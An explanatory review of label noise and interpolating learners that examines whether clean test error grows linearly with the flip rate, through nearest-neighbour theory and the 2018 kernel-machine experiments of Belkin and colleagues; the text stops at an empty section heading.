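# Does clean test error grow linearly with label noise when a learner fits its training data exactly? Belkin et al. (2018) and the work that followed

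## The claim, and the difference between clean and noisy test error

In supervised classification, a learning method uses a training set to produce a predictor, a rule that assigns a class to any new input. Each example in the training set pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label naming its class, such as "cat" or "dog". The usual measure of success is the test error, the probability that the predictor gets a new input wrong.

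Training labels contain mistakes, which researchers call label noise. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, name human error, faulty measurement and labellers' biases among the causes, and add that large data sets often get their labels from crowd workers or automatically from the web. In the simplest model for two classes, each training label is wrong with probability p, called the flip probability, independently of the input. Every label is right at p = 0, while at p = 1/2 each label is equally likely to be right or wrong.

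An interpolating learner fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. If the training set labels a photograph of a cat as a dog, the learner predicts "dog" for that photograph. Large neural networks do this when trained for long enough, and the simple rule of copying the label of the nearest training example does it too. One common expectation is that error on correctly labelled test data grows in proportion to the share of wrong training labels, so that doubling the share doubles the error. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, attribute that expectation to three earlier works. Whether those works support it depends on the learner and on what "error" and "linear" mean.

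### Why theorists expected exact fitting to fail

Classical learning theory bounds the gap between a predictor's error on its training set and its error on new data. *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) recounts that many of these bounds have the form √(V/n), up to minor factors, where n is the number of training examples and V measures how rich the set of available predictors is. One such measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the predictors in the set can label in every possible way. A method that can fit any pattern of wrong labels on 1,000 training examples needs a set of predictors with V of at least 1,000. The bound on the gap is then at least 1, which allows any test error.

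The standard remedy was to avoid fitting the training data exactly. Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, describe the classical wisdom as balancing fit to the training data against the complexity of the predictor. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, give the same advice in terms of program length, saying that a learner should accept some training errors if that makes the predictor much shorter to write down.

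A bound that allows any error does not prove that the error is large, but large error was expected anyway. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) write in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that classical theory suggests an interpolating method will typically do no better on new data than a random function. They give the example of a polynomial with enough terms to pass through every noisy data point, whose predictions become arbitrarily bad as the data grow.

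Some interpolating learners do fail in this way, while others are barely affected. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, built a two-class task with one informative feature and 16 irrelevant ones, and flipped each label with probability 0.2 or 0.1 depending on the informative feature. The Bayes error, the lowest test error any predictor can reach, is 0.15 on this task. Five learners trained on 4,096 examples had the same training error, 0.001, but different excess risks, meaning test error above the Bayes error. The excess risk was 0.005 for a random forest, 0.064 for gradient boosting, 0.125 for the nearest-neighbour rule and 0.131 for a full-depth decision tree. The fifth learner, which Nikolaou designed to memorise the training labels but ignore them when predicting on other inputs, had an excess risk of 0.001.

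### Two test errors and the identity between them

Nikolaou's figures compare predictions with noisy test labels. Comparing the same predictions with correct labels would give different numbers. The clean test error, written c below, is the probability that the prediction for a new input differs from its correct label. The noisy test error is the probability that the prediction differs from a label corrupted in the same way as the training labels. An experimenter who adds the noise artificially can measure both, but someone whose data already contained mistakes can usually measure only the noisy test error.

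For two classes a short calculation links them. With probability 1 − p the test label is correct, and the predictor disagrees with it when the predictor is wrong, which contributes (1 − p)c. With probability p the test label is wrong. There are only two classes, so the predictor now disagrees with the label exactly when the predictor is right, and this contributes p(1 − c). The sum is

noisy error = p + (1 − 2p)c.

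Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) prove this relation as a lemma in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* and also give it solved for the clean error, c = (noisy error − p)/(1 − 2p).

When p = 0.1, a perfect predictor (c = 0) has a noisy error of 0.10, because it disagrees with the one test label in ten that is wrong. A predictor with c = 0.1 has a noisy error of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The table shows the noisy error at other noise levels, for a predictor that the training noise has not harmed and for one whose clean error equals p.

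| Flip probability p | Noisy error if c = 0 | Noisy error if c = p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The middle column is a straight line with slope one, even though its predictor has zero clean error. Any predictor whose clean error c stays fixed as p changes has a noisy error exactly linear in p, with slope 1 − 2c. A linear rise in noisy test error is therefore not evidence that clean error rises. In the right-hand column, clean error is exactly linear in p, but noisy error is 2p(1 − p), a curve that starts with slope two and flattens as p nears 1/2. Harel and colleagues plot both errors side by side for the networks they study, and get the curve against noisy labels and the line against clean ones.

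When the noise is heavy, the factor 1 − 2p also means that two learners with quite different clean errors can have nearly equal noisy errors. At p = 0.4 the factor is 0.2, so a noisy error two percentage points above the Bayes error corresponds to a clean error of ten per cent.

The identity assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the input. If some regions of the input space have more flips than others, the identity still holds at each point, but averaging over the points adds a term equal to minus twice the covariance between the local flip rate and the predictor's mistakes. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) relates the two errors through a covariance of this kind. An interpolating learner plausibly errs most where the flips are densest, which would make its noisy error lower than the value calculated from the average flip rate and c alone. Nikolaou's task has uneven noise,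 with 1 − 2p equal to 0.8 in one half and 0.6 in the other, so the nearest-neighbour rule's excess of 0.125 translates into a clean error between 0.16 and 0.21.

### More than two classes, and two ways to count the noise

With K classes, a wrong predictor can disagree with a wrong label, so the formula changes. Suppose a share w of labels is wrong, with each of the K − 1 wrong classes equally likely; Ghosh and colleagues call this symmetric noise. A correct prediction disagrees with the test label with probability w. A wrong prediction agrees with it only if the noise happens to pick the predicted class, which has probability w/(K − 1). Adding the two cases gives

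noisy error = w + (1 − wK/(K − 1))c,

which is also what the general formula of Ghosh and colleagues becomes for classification error. Setting K = 2 and w = p recovers the two-class identity.

Many experiments count the noise differently. They take a randomised fraction ε of the labels and redraw each one uniformly from all K classes. A redrawn label lands on the correct class with probability 1/K, so the share that ends up wrong is only ε(K − 1)/K, a conversion that *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) also spells out. In these terms the identity reads

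noisy error = ε(K − 1)/K + (1 − ε)c.

Belkin and colleagues state this for the Bayes-optimal classifier. They note that its noisy error is linear in ε, and equals ε/2 when there are two classes and the original labels have no noise. They call the labels "flipped", but their formula fits labels that are redrawn at random. If a fraction ε of the labels were actually wrong, a perfect classifier would have a noisy error of ε, not ε/2.

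The fraction of labels randomised, ε, can be much larger than the fraction that end up wrong, p. Randomising 80 per cent of the labels makes 40 per cent of them wrong with two classes and 72 per cent wrong with ten. With two classes, p = ε/2, so a clean error that rises one for one with p rises only half as fast against ε. Readers therefore need to know which quantity is on the horizontal axis to interpret a slope.

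### Noise profiles and the three regimes

Mallinar and colleagues introduced the noise profile to separate the lasting effect of label noise from the ordinary error of a small sample. For each level of noise in the training labels, the noise profile gives the limit that the expected test error approaches as the sample size n grows to infinity. Experiments can only estimate this limit from large finite samples.

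They sort learning methods by the same limit, in both classification and regression. In regression, the targets are real numbers, the error is the mean squared difference, and the noise is a random amount with variance σ² added to each target.

| Regime | Limit in classification, K balanced classes | Limit in regression |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | the lowest achievable error | the lowest achievable error |
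| Tempered | above the lowest achievable error, below 1 − 1/K | above the lowest achievable error, but finite |
| Catastrophic | 1 − 1/K, the error of random guessing | infinity |

For two classes where the input determines the correct label, Kornowski and colleagues state the regimes in terms of the limit of the clean error, which is 0, between 0 and 1/2, or 1/2. The choice of test labels does not change which regime applies because, by the identity, when p is below 1/2 a clean error of 0 corresponds to a noisy error of p, and a clean error of 1/2 to a noisy error of 1/2. The choice does change the shape of the profile, as the table of noisy errors showed.

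A method can be tempered in one limit and benign in another, depending on whether the input dimension d grows with the number of examples n. Mallinar and colleagues hold d fixed while n grows, and argue that this is the realistic limit. Kornowski and colleagues also let d grow with n. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all results on benign overfitting in neural networks concern data whose dimension far exceeds the number of examples.

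Tempered overfitting does not imply a linear relation. A clean error that settles at p², at √p/2 or at 0.01 for every positive noise level would also be tempered. But if the relation is linear, the endpoints of the clean profile determine its slope. A learner that learns the task perfectly from correct labels has c = 0 at p = 0. At p = 1/2 the training labels are independent of the true labels, so a learner that treats the two classes alike has an expected clean error of 1/2. The only straight line through both points is c = p. If clean error instead rises with slope 0.3 near p = 0, the profile must bend upward or jump somewhere before p = 1/2. Mallinar and colleagues observe that their classification profiles all seem to approach lines of slope one, and call this far from trivial because many other shapes were possible. Since the endpoints account for the slope of a straight profile, the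 remaining question is why the profiles are straight.

### What "linear" can mean

The strictest reading is an exact line: in the limit of large samples, c equals a constant times p at every noise level.

Theorists often prove the weaker claim that c is of order p, meaning that for some positive constants a and b, c lies between ap and bp once the sample is large. The curve need not be straight between those bounds, and the proof may leave the constants unspecified. Such a result rules out a clean error that behaves like p² or √p near zero, but does not determine the slope. Kornowski and colleagues prove a theorem of this type for one-dimensional inputs.

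Some results give only an upper bound on the error. *Deep lifts* (2026) studies regression in which an adversary changes a share of the training labels by a bounded amount. It shows that the remaining error is at most proportional to that share, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the network's width. This doesn't establish that the error grows with the share, because a learner unharmed by the altered labels would also satisfy the bound.

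In regression, "linear" usually means linear in the noise variance, so the excess squared error equals a constant times σ². Doubling the noise's standard deviation σ therefore quadruples the excess. The constant corresponds to the slope in classification, but the two are not interchangeable, because the constant multiplies a variance and the slope multiplies the share of wrong labels. Mallinar and colleagues note that the constant is generally below one for the kernel methods they analyse, and suggest that classification and regression differ in their sensitivity to noise.

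### The wording of the claim and the works behind it

Kornowski and colleagues study two-layer neural networks on a two-class problem and measure clean test error throughout. They make the claim twice in the March 2024 revision of their paper, which first appeared in 2023. When defining the regimes, they note that the literature has paid special attention to cases where clean error "scales monotonically or even linearly with the noise level p". Later, after a theorem that allows a wide range of errors, they cite earlier research as a reason to expect clean error to grow linearly with p in many cases. They then prove a sharper theorem under a stronger assumption.

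This statement is cautious. It covers "many cases", gives no slope, and serves to motivate a conjecture, so none of their proofs depends on it. However, it clearly refers to clean error.

Both sentences cite the same three works. Belkin, Ma and Mandal report experiments with kernel machines. Chatterji and Long, cited in the 2021 journal version, bound the error of maximum-margin linear classifiers. Manoj and Srebro analyse a rule that returns the shortest program fitting the data. The theorems in the last two works concern noisy test error, so a reader has to apply the identity before comparing them with the claim.

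The first citation, "Belkin et al., 2018b", is easy to misread because Mikhail Belkin was first author of two papers on interpolation that year. In the reference list, 2018b is the paper of kernel experiments with Ma and Mandal. The other, 2018a, is *Overfitting or Perfect Fitting?*, written with Daniel Hsu and Partha Mitra, which proves risk bounds for rules that interpolate. Kornowski and colleagues mention 2018a in their survey of related work, but do not cite it for the linear relation.

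## The nearest-neighbour rule, where the relation is exact

The linear relation holds exactly for the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which is older and simpler than the learners in the three cited works, and a few lines of algebra show why. The rule stores the training set and gives each new input the label of the closest training input, usually measured by straight-line distance. It fits its training data exactly because each training input is its own nearest neighbour, except when the same input occurs twice with different labels, which no predictor can fit.

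In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) call the nearest-neighbour rule the prominent exception to the usual practice of avoiding an exact fit, and count it among the oldest and best understood classification methods.

### From a copied label to the clean error

Suppose the input determines the correct label and noise flips each training label with probability p. Let q be the clean error the rule would have if all n training labels were correct. Then q is the probability that a test point and its nearest training example belong to different classes.

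The rule chooses the neighbour by looking only at inputs, so flipping labels doesn't change which example it copies. With probability 1 − q the neighbour belongs to the right class, and the prediction is wrong if noise flipped its label, which contributes (1 − q)p. With probability q the neighbour belongs to the wrong class, and the prediction is wrong unless a flip happens to correct it, which contributes q(1 − p). The sum is

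clean error = p + (1 − 2p)q.

For any fixed n, this is a straight line in p with slope 1 − 2q. It goes from q at p = 0 to 1/2 at p = 1/2. If q is 0.04, the clean error is 0.132 at p = 0.1 and 0.224 at p = 0.2.

As n grows, the nearest neighbour gets closer, and only inputs near the boundary between the classes have a nearest neighbour on the other side. For inputs spread evenly over an interval with one boundary in the middle, q is about 1/(2n). For d-dimensional inputs and a smooth boundary, q falls roughly as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes about 2^d times as many examples. In the limit, q is zero and the clean error equals p, so the slope is exactly one.

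The identity between the two errors gives a limiting noisy error of 2p(1 − p). In the limit, the copied label and the test label are independent noisy versions of the same correct label, so they disagree when exactly one is wrong.

### Cover and Hart's bound

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved the general result for noisy test error in 1967. Let η(x) be the probability that an observed label at input x is the first of the two classes. For large n, the copied label and the test label behave like two independent draws with this probability, so they disagree with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). The noisy error converges to the average of this disagreement probability over inputs. They showed that this limit is at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the Bayes error, and so at most 2R.

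If every label has the same flip probability p < 1/2, the Bayes error is p and the nearest-neighbour rule's limiting error is 2p(1 − p), which equals Cover and Hart's upper bound. Uniform flips are therefore the worst case for the rule at a given Bayes error.

Cover and Hart assumed that the inputs have a probability density, and that both the density and η are continuous almost everywhere. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved the same limit for all distributions. One of the paper's two proofs replaces η with a continuous function g that is close to it on average. The nearest neighbour converges to x, so the value of g at the neighbour converges to g(x). To bound the error from replacing η, the proof uses a lemma of Charles Stone, which states that the average of a non-negative function at the nearest neighbour is at most a constant,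 depending only on d, times its average at the input itself. So g is also close to η on average at the neighbours. The linear relation therefore holds however irregular the boundary between the classes is, although q may shrink very slowly when the boundary is irregular.

Cover and Hart's limit is an average over training sets, but in practice the rule is trained on only one. Devroye showed that the error of the rule trained on a single random sample converges in probability to the same limit, provided that no individual input value has positive probability. Without this condition, convergence can fail. If all inputs were identical and the rule broke ties in favour of the earliest example, it would always predict that example's label. Its clean error would be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages to p although no trained rule has an error near p.

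The clean relation still holds when the noise varies with the input. The limiting clean error at each x is the local flip rate, so the overall clean error is the average flip rate, which is the share of wrong labels. The limiting noisy error is lower than 2p(1 − p), where p is now the average flip rate, by twice the variance of the local flip rate. This variance is the covariance between flip rate and mistakes for the nearest-neighbour rule.

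Nikolaou's task has flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1 on its two halves. The limiting clean error is 0.15 and the limiting noisy error is 0.25, slightly below Cover and Hart's bound of 0.255. With 4,096 examples, the measured noisy error was 0.273. The 16 irrelevant features affect the distances, so some nearest neighbours still come from the wrong class. The excess over the 0.25 limit suggests that roughly 3 to 5 per cent of them do.

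### More than two classes

Suppose there are K classes and symmetric noise makes a share w of the labels wrong. A neighbour from the right class then gives a wrong prediction with probability w. A neighbour from a wrong class gives a correct prediction only if noise changes its label to the right class, which has probability w/(K − 1). The clean error is therefore w + (1 − wK/(K − 1))q, which tends to w as q tends to zero. In this limit, the slope against the share of wrong labels is one for any number of classes, and the slope against the randomised fraction ε is (K − 1)/K, or 0.9 with ten classes.

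The limiting noisy error is 2w − w²K/(K − 1). Cover and Hart's bound for K classes is 2R − R²K/(K − 1), so uniform noise again attains it. With ten classes and a fifth of the labels wrong, the clean error tends to 0.2 and the noisy error to about 0.356.

### Replacing the copy with a vote

The k-nearest-neighbour rule takes a majority vote among the k closest training labels. Keep k fixed and odd, and let n grow until all k neighbours almost always belong to the right class. With k = 3, the vote is wrong if two or three of the labels are wrong. Two wrong labels have probability 3p²(1 − p) and three have probability p³, so the clean error is

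3p²(1 − p) + p³ = p²(3 − 2p).

At p = 0.1, the clean error is 0.028 with three neighbours and 0.1 with one. For any odd k, it is the probability that more than half of k independent labels are wrong.

| Flip probability p | Clean error, k = 1 | Clean error, k = 3 | Clean error, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.104 | 0.058 |
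| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.163 |
| 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 |

With three neighbours, the curve starts flat and steepens until its slope reaches 1.5 at p = 1/2. Doubling a small flip probability roughly quadruples the clean error with k = 3 and multiplies it by nearly eight with k = 5. All these rules are tempered, since for any fixed k the limiting clean error is positive whenever p is positive, but that error is linear in p only when k = 1.

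Measuring error against noisy test labels hides most of this difference. For k = 3, the clean error grows only like p² near p = 0, but the noisy error is p + (1 − 2p)p²(3 − 2p), which rises with slope one near p = 0 and is 0.122 at p = 0.1.

The three-neighbour vote no longer interpolates. At a training input, it counts that input's own label and the labels of the two nearest other inputs. When p = 0.1, both of those other labels are correct 81 per cent of the time, so the vote overrules 81 per cent of the wrong labels, along with 1 per cent of the correct ones. In total, it does not reproduce a fraction p(1 − p) of the training labels, which is 9 per cent here.

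Letting k grow with n removes the remaining error for any p below 1/2. k must tend to infinity so that the majority vote becomes reliable, and k/n must tend to zero so that the neighbours stay close to the new input. On Nikolaou's task, a vote among about √n neighbours (64 of the 4,096 examples) had an excess risk of 0.001, compared with 0.125 for a single neighbour.

### Why copying gives a straight line

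The derivation for one neighbour applies to any rule that copies a single training label and chooses which one without using the labels. Copying the second-nearest neighbour's label, or that of a neighbour picked at random from the ten nearest, gives the same formula with a different q.

Changing the weights in a weighted vote can abruptly end the linear relation. Suppose the three nearest labels have weights 1, 1/2 and 1/4. The two farther labels total 3/4, so they cannot outvote the nearest one, and the limiting clean error is p. If the weights are 1, 0.7 and 0.49 instead, any two labels outvote the third, and the limit becomes p²(3 − 2p). Some weighted schemes interpolate by giving a neighbour unlimited weight as its distance shrinks to zero, yet still average away the noise.

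Copying fully explains why the nearest-neighbour profile is straight, but other interpolating learners need a separate argument if they use the labels to decide which examples influence a prediction. A full-depth decision tree, for example, uses the labels to choose its splits, but its excess risk on Nikolaou's task was close to that of the nearest-neighbour rule.

In regression, excess error can grow linearly with the noise variance even when the learner does not copy individual targets. Mallinar and colleagues note that the excess squared error of the nearest-neighbour rule tends to the noise variance σ². Averaging k neighbouring targets reduces the excess to σ²/k, which is still proportional to σ². A majority vote in classification behaves differently because it discards the minority labels. A linear relation is therefore weaker evidence in regression than in classification about how a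 learner treats individual noisy labels.

### Copying and voting on handwritten digits

Mallinar and colleagues compared the two kinds of rule on MNIST images of handwritten digits, which they classed as even or odd. One rule copied the label of the nearest training image, and the other took a vote among the k nearest, with k growing like log n. The researchers flipped varying proportions of the training labels and measured error on clean test labels at several training-set sizes, averaging over five runs.

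As n grew, the copying rule's error at nonzero noise levelled off above zero, while the voting rule's error approached zero. Neural networks trained on the same task behaved like one rule or the other, depending on how long training lasted.

A majority vote among even a few neighbours greatly reduces the error. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and the natural logarithm of 60,000 is about 11. If 11 neighbours all belong to the right class and each label is wrong with probability 0.2, the majority is wrong 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a single neighbour.

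The experiment shows that real images lie close enough together for the large-sample limits to be informative. The nearest-neighbour rule's expected clean error is linear in p regardless of this result, because the flips are independent of the images. On any data set whose original labels are correct, that error is p + (1 − 2p)q, where q depends on the data and on n but not on p.

### How much of the noise reaches new predictions

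Nikolaou describes the same behaviour in terms of information, separating the label noise that a trained model stores from the noise it expresses. Storage is the information the model holds about its training labels beyond what the inputs reveal. Every interpolating learner stores all of the label noise, because running it on the training inputs recovers the training labels. On Nikolaou's task, the noise is 0.595 bits per example, or about 2,437 bits for 4,096 examples.

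Expressed information measures how much a learner's prediction on a fixed new input varies when the learner is retrained on many fresh samples. It is the entropy of those predictions, which is zero if they never change and one bit if the two classes come up equally often. Nikolaou proves that for the nearest-neighbour rule, with η continuous, the average expressed information tends to exactly the label noise per example, and writes that the rule "passes on all the noise it stores". The measured value was 0.642 bits per prediction, somewhat above the limit of 0.595. The learner built to memorise labels and ignore them on new inputs stores just as much but expressed only 0.007 bits.

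With uniform flips, the expressed information tends to the entropy of a label that is wrong with probability p, which is not linear in p. The entropy is 0.286 bits at p = 0.05 and 0.469 bits at p = 0.1, so this doubling of the noise raises the expressed information by about 64 per cent, while the clean error doubles. For two classes, Nikolaou's theory converts exactly between information and error, because the entropy determines how often a prediction differs from the learner's most common answer at that input. For the nearest-neighbour rule, that answer is eventually the correct one, and predictions differ from it with probability p.

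If predictions behave like fresh noisy labels, two copies of the rule trained on independent samples should disagree about as often as one copy disagrees with a noisy test label. Nikolaou measured a disagreement of 29.5 per cent between copies and a test error of 27.3 per cent. Two random forests, which fit their noisy training labels almost as exactly, disagreed on only 1.4 per cent of new inputs, although each had an error of 15.4 per cent on noisy test labels.

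## Kernel machines trained on corrupted labels: the 2018 experiments

Unlike a nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts from a single training label, a kernel machine combines all the training labels, yet it can still fit every one exactly. Belkin and colleagues trained kernel machines on corrupted labels, and Kornowski and colleagues cite this work as one of their three reasons to expect clean error to grow linearly with p. But the test labels in these experiments carried the same noise as the training labels, so the published figures are noisy test errors, and most of their rise would occur even for a perfect predictor.

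### How a kernel machine fits its labels

A kernel K(x, z) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Belkin and colleagues used two of them:

Gaussian kernel: K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2s²))

Laplacian kernel: K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖/s)

Here ‖x − z‖ is the straight-line distance between the inputs x and z. Both kernels equal 1 when x = z and fall towards 0 as the distance grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth s. The Gaussian kernel is smooth everywhere, while the Laplacian kernel has a sharp peak at x = z.

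The machine centres one copy of the kernel on each training input and adds the copies with weights:

f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x).

With two classes, the labels are +1 and −1 and the prediction is the sign of f(x). Fitting the labels exactly means that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example, which gives n linear equations for the n weights. The solution is α = K⁻¹y, where K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs. The inverse exists for both kernels as long as no input occurs twice. With more classes, the researchers turned each label into a list of zeros with a single 1 and fitted one function per class.

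Infinitely many other functions fit the same labels. Each kernel has a space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, with a norm ‖f‖ that is larger for functions that vary more sharply. Among the functions in this space that fit the labels, the one with weights K⁻¹y has the smallest norm, so it is called the minimum-norm interpolant. Its squared norm is yᵀK⁻¹y.

When two training inputs are close together, with a kernel value of 0.99, a wrong label greatly increases the norm of the function that fits them. If both labels are +1, the squared norm is 2/1.99, or about 1. If noise flips one label, the squared norm is 2/0.01, or 200, because the function has to change from +1 to −1 over a short distance.

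The weights α depend on the labels, but f(x) can also be written as a weighted sum of the labels, w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ, where the weights w depend only on the inputs. A two-class kernel machine is therefore a weighted vote over the whole training set, in which some weights may be negative. If one weight outweighs all the others combined, the machine copies that example's label, as the nearest-neighbour rule does. If the weight is spread over many examples, wrong labels can cancel out. Experiments are needed to find out which happens on real data, because the formula allows both.

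### Fitting exactly without added noise

Belkin and colleagues call a classifier "overfitted" if it has zero classification error on the training set, and "interpolated" if it also has zero squared error. With two classes, an overfitted classifier only needs f(xᵢ) to have the same sign as the label, while an interpolated one needs f(xᵢ) to equal the label, +1 or −1. Both fit every training label, so both are interpolating learners in the broader sense. In the noise experiments, they obtained overfitted classifiers by running EigenPro, an iterative method, until no training errors remained, and interpolated classifiers by solving the linear equations directly.

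They first tested six real data sets without adding noise: MNIST (digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects), TIMIT and HINT-S (speech), and 20 Newsgroups (text). The table compares the interpolated machine's test error with the lowest test error that the iterative method reached when checked after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 passes through the data.

| Test error, % | Gaussian, interpolated | Gaussian, best pass | Laplacian, interpolated | Laplacian, best pass |
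|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| SVHN | 24.30 | 23.82 | 23.54 | 23.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.56 | 50.74 | 48.75 | 48.79 |
| TIMIT | 36.61 | 36.56 | 36.51 | 36.50 |
| HINT-S | 13.67 | 13.10 | 12.65 | 12.67 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 38.75 | 36.15 | 33.95 | 34.20 |

Stopping early lowered test error by at most 2.6 percentage points, and usually by less than one. The comparison slightly favours early stopping, because it uses the test error to choose the best pass. Exact fitting therefore raised test error only a little on these data sets, but the results do not show how that increase changes with label noise.

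### The effort of fitting random labels

Fitting noise is much harder with one of the two kernels than with the other. Belkin and colleagues counted the passes EigenPro needed to reach zero training error, first with the original labels and then with random ones.

| Passes to zero training error | MNIST | SVHN | TIMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian, original labels | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Laplacian, random labels | 7 | 21 | 4 |
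| Gaussian, original labels | 20 | 46 | 7 |
| Gaussian, random labels | 873 | 1,066 | 22 |

Belkin et al. (2018) write that fitting random labels took the Laplacian kernel no more than twice as long as fitting the original labels, although the ratio for SVHN is 2.6. They compare this with the factor of about three that earlier work found for neural networks.

Gradient descent is slow with a Gaussian kernel because the kernel is smooth. It corrects the training error separately along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix, at a speed proportional to the eigenvalue. Belkin (2018) proved in *Approximation beats concentration?* that for smooth kernels the i-th eigenvalue is at most a constant times exp(−C·i^(1/d)), whatever the data. Random labels have components along all the eigenvectors, including those with tiny eigenvalues, where progress almost stops. In the recorded talk *Fit Without Fear*,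 Belkin (2018) showed gradient descent with a Gaussian kernel fitting a step function from 0 to 1. The fit after a million iterations was almost the same as after a hundred. EigenPro reduces the problem by shrinking the largest eigenvalues, which allows larger step sizes.

Despite this difference in effort, the two kernels had similar test errors, with and without added noise. Belkin and colleagues conclude that test performance depends on the shape of the kernel and not on optimisation.

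### The error that no predictor can avoid

If the inputs determine the labels, a machine that fits the training data exactly might have found the right rule, and classical theory can explain its success. Belkin et al. (2018) therefore added label noise to ensure that the Bayes error was above zero. Their Proposition 1 applies the identity for redrawn labels to the best possible classifier, whose noisy error becomes 1 − ε times the original Bayes error plus ε times the error of a random guess. The best classifier stays the same because redrawing adds an equal amount to the probability of every class at every input, which leaves the most probable class unchanged. If the original labels have no noise, the optimal error grows linearly with ε, as ε/2 with two classes and 0.9ε with ten.

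Belkin and colleagues use the proposition to judge their results. They report that adding label noise raised the test error by slightly less than the noise level ε, as it would for nearly optimal classifiers, and they argue from this that kernel machines are robust to noise. The result reflects the optimum as much as the machines, since the optimal error also rises more slowly than ε.

### Two synthetic problems and two real ones

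The first synthetic problem has inputs with 50 coordinates and two equally likely classes. The first coordinate follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred at 0 for one class and at 10 for the other. The other 49 coordinates are uniform between −1 and 1 and carry no information about the class. A threshold at 5 on the first coordinate separates the classes almost perfectly.

With no added noise, Gaussian-kernel machines reached optimal accuracy. Adding 1 per cent noise increased their norm more than tenfold, but Belkin and colleagues report that both the overfitted and the interpolated machines still had an error of 1 per cent, "the Bayes optimal level". At 10 per cent noise, the machines were slightly worse than optimal.

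The 1 per cent result is hard to convert into a clean error because it is unclear whether the researchers flipped or redrew 1 per cent of the labels. If they flipped them, the optimal error is 1 per cent and the clean error is about zero. If they redrew them, the optimal error with two classes is 0.5 per cent, by Proposition 1. An error of 1 per cent is then about what the nearest-neighbour rule would have in the large-sample limit, and the clean error equals p. The statement that the machines matched the optimum favours flipping, but a difference of half a percentage point in error is enough to change the slope from zero to one.

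For the second synthetic problem, the researchers moved the two classes closer together, to two standard deviations apart, which raised the Bayes error to about 15.9 per cent. The interpolating machine's error stayed within 5 percentage points of the optimum, with or without added label noise. Adding noise barely changed the machine's norm, since the overlap between the classes had already produced conflicting labels.

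MNIST and TIMIT form a similar pair of real data sets. Almost all MNIST digits are easy to recognise, and the best published error rate at the time was below 0.3 per cent. On TIMIT, where the task is to identify speech sounds, the best systems were wrong more than 30 per cent of the time. Adding 1 per cent noise to MNIST increased the norm significantly, while even 10 per cent changed it little on TIMIT. Test error rose gradually on both data sets and was similar for overfitted and interpolated machines.

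### Why noise makes the norm grow

The growth of the norm mattered to the researchers because many theoretical guarantees for kernel machines depend on it. Their Theorem 1 concerns the Gaussian kernel and data on which the input does not fully determine the label. With high probability, every function h in the kernel's space that overfits n training examples satisfies

‖h‖ > A exp(B n^(1/d)),

where A and B are positive constants. The function must also have the correct sign by some fixed margin t on a fixed share of the examples. Without this condition, dividing h by a large number would shrink its norm without changing any prediction.

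The proof derives how large R must be for the set of functions with norm below R to contain one that overfits. The fat-shattering dimension V measures how rich this set is. It is the largest number of points that can be given thresholds so that, for every pattern of above and below, some function in the set lies on the required side of each threshold by at least γ. A classical theorem bounds the gap between training loss and expected loss by C₁γ + C₂√(V/n) for all functions in the set at once.

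An overfitted function has zero training loss, but its expected loss cannot be near zero because some inputs occur with both labels. The gap between the two losses is therefore at least a positive constant, so for small enough γ, V must be at least proportional to n.

The final step uses Belkin's result that V is at most of order (log(R/γ))^d. The values of a function on a grid almost determine it if it lies in the space of a smooth kernel. With m grid points, spaced about m^(−1/d) apart, the error in reconstructing a function of norm R is at most of order R exp(−C·m^(1/d)). About (log(R/γ))^d points bring this error below γ, so functions in the set cannot realise arbitrary patterns on many more points than that. Since V must grow like n, log R must grow at least like n^(1/d), which gives the bound.

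Most guarantees for kernel machines bound the gap between training and test loss by an expression of the form C₁ + C₂‖f‖^a/n^b. If the norm ‖f‖ grows faster than any power of n, this expression tends to infinity and the bound gives no guarantee. Belkin and colleagues knew of two bounds that depend only on the logarithm of the norm, but neither covers interpolated machines.

The theorem gives little information about the norm at any particular sample size. With d = 50, raising n from a thousand to a million increases n^(1/d) only from 1.15 to 1.32. The measured norms are better evidence that the problem already arises in practice. They grew quickly with n on the synthetic data, and by more than a factor of ten with 1 per cent noise. The theorem also covers only smooth kernels, so it does not apply to the Laplacian.

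### Belkin's restatement in 2021

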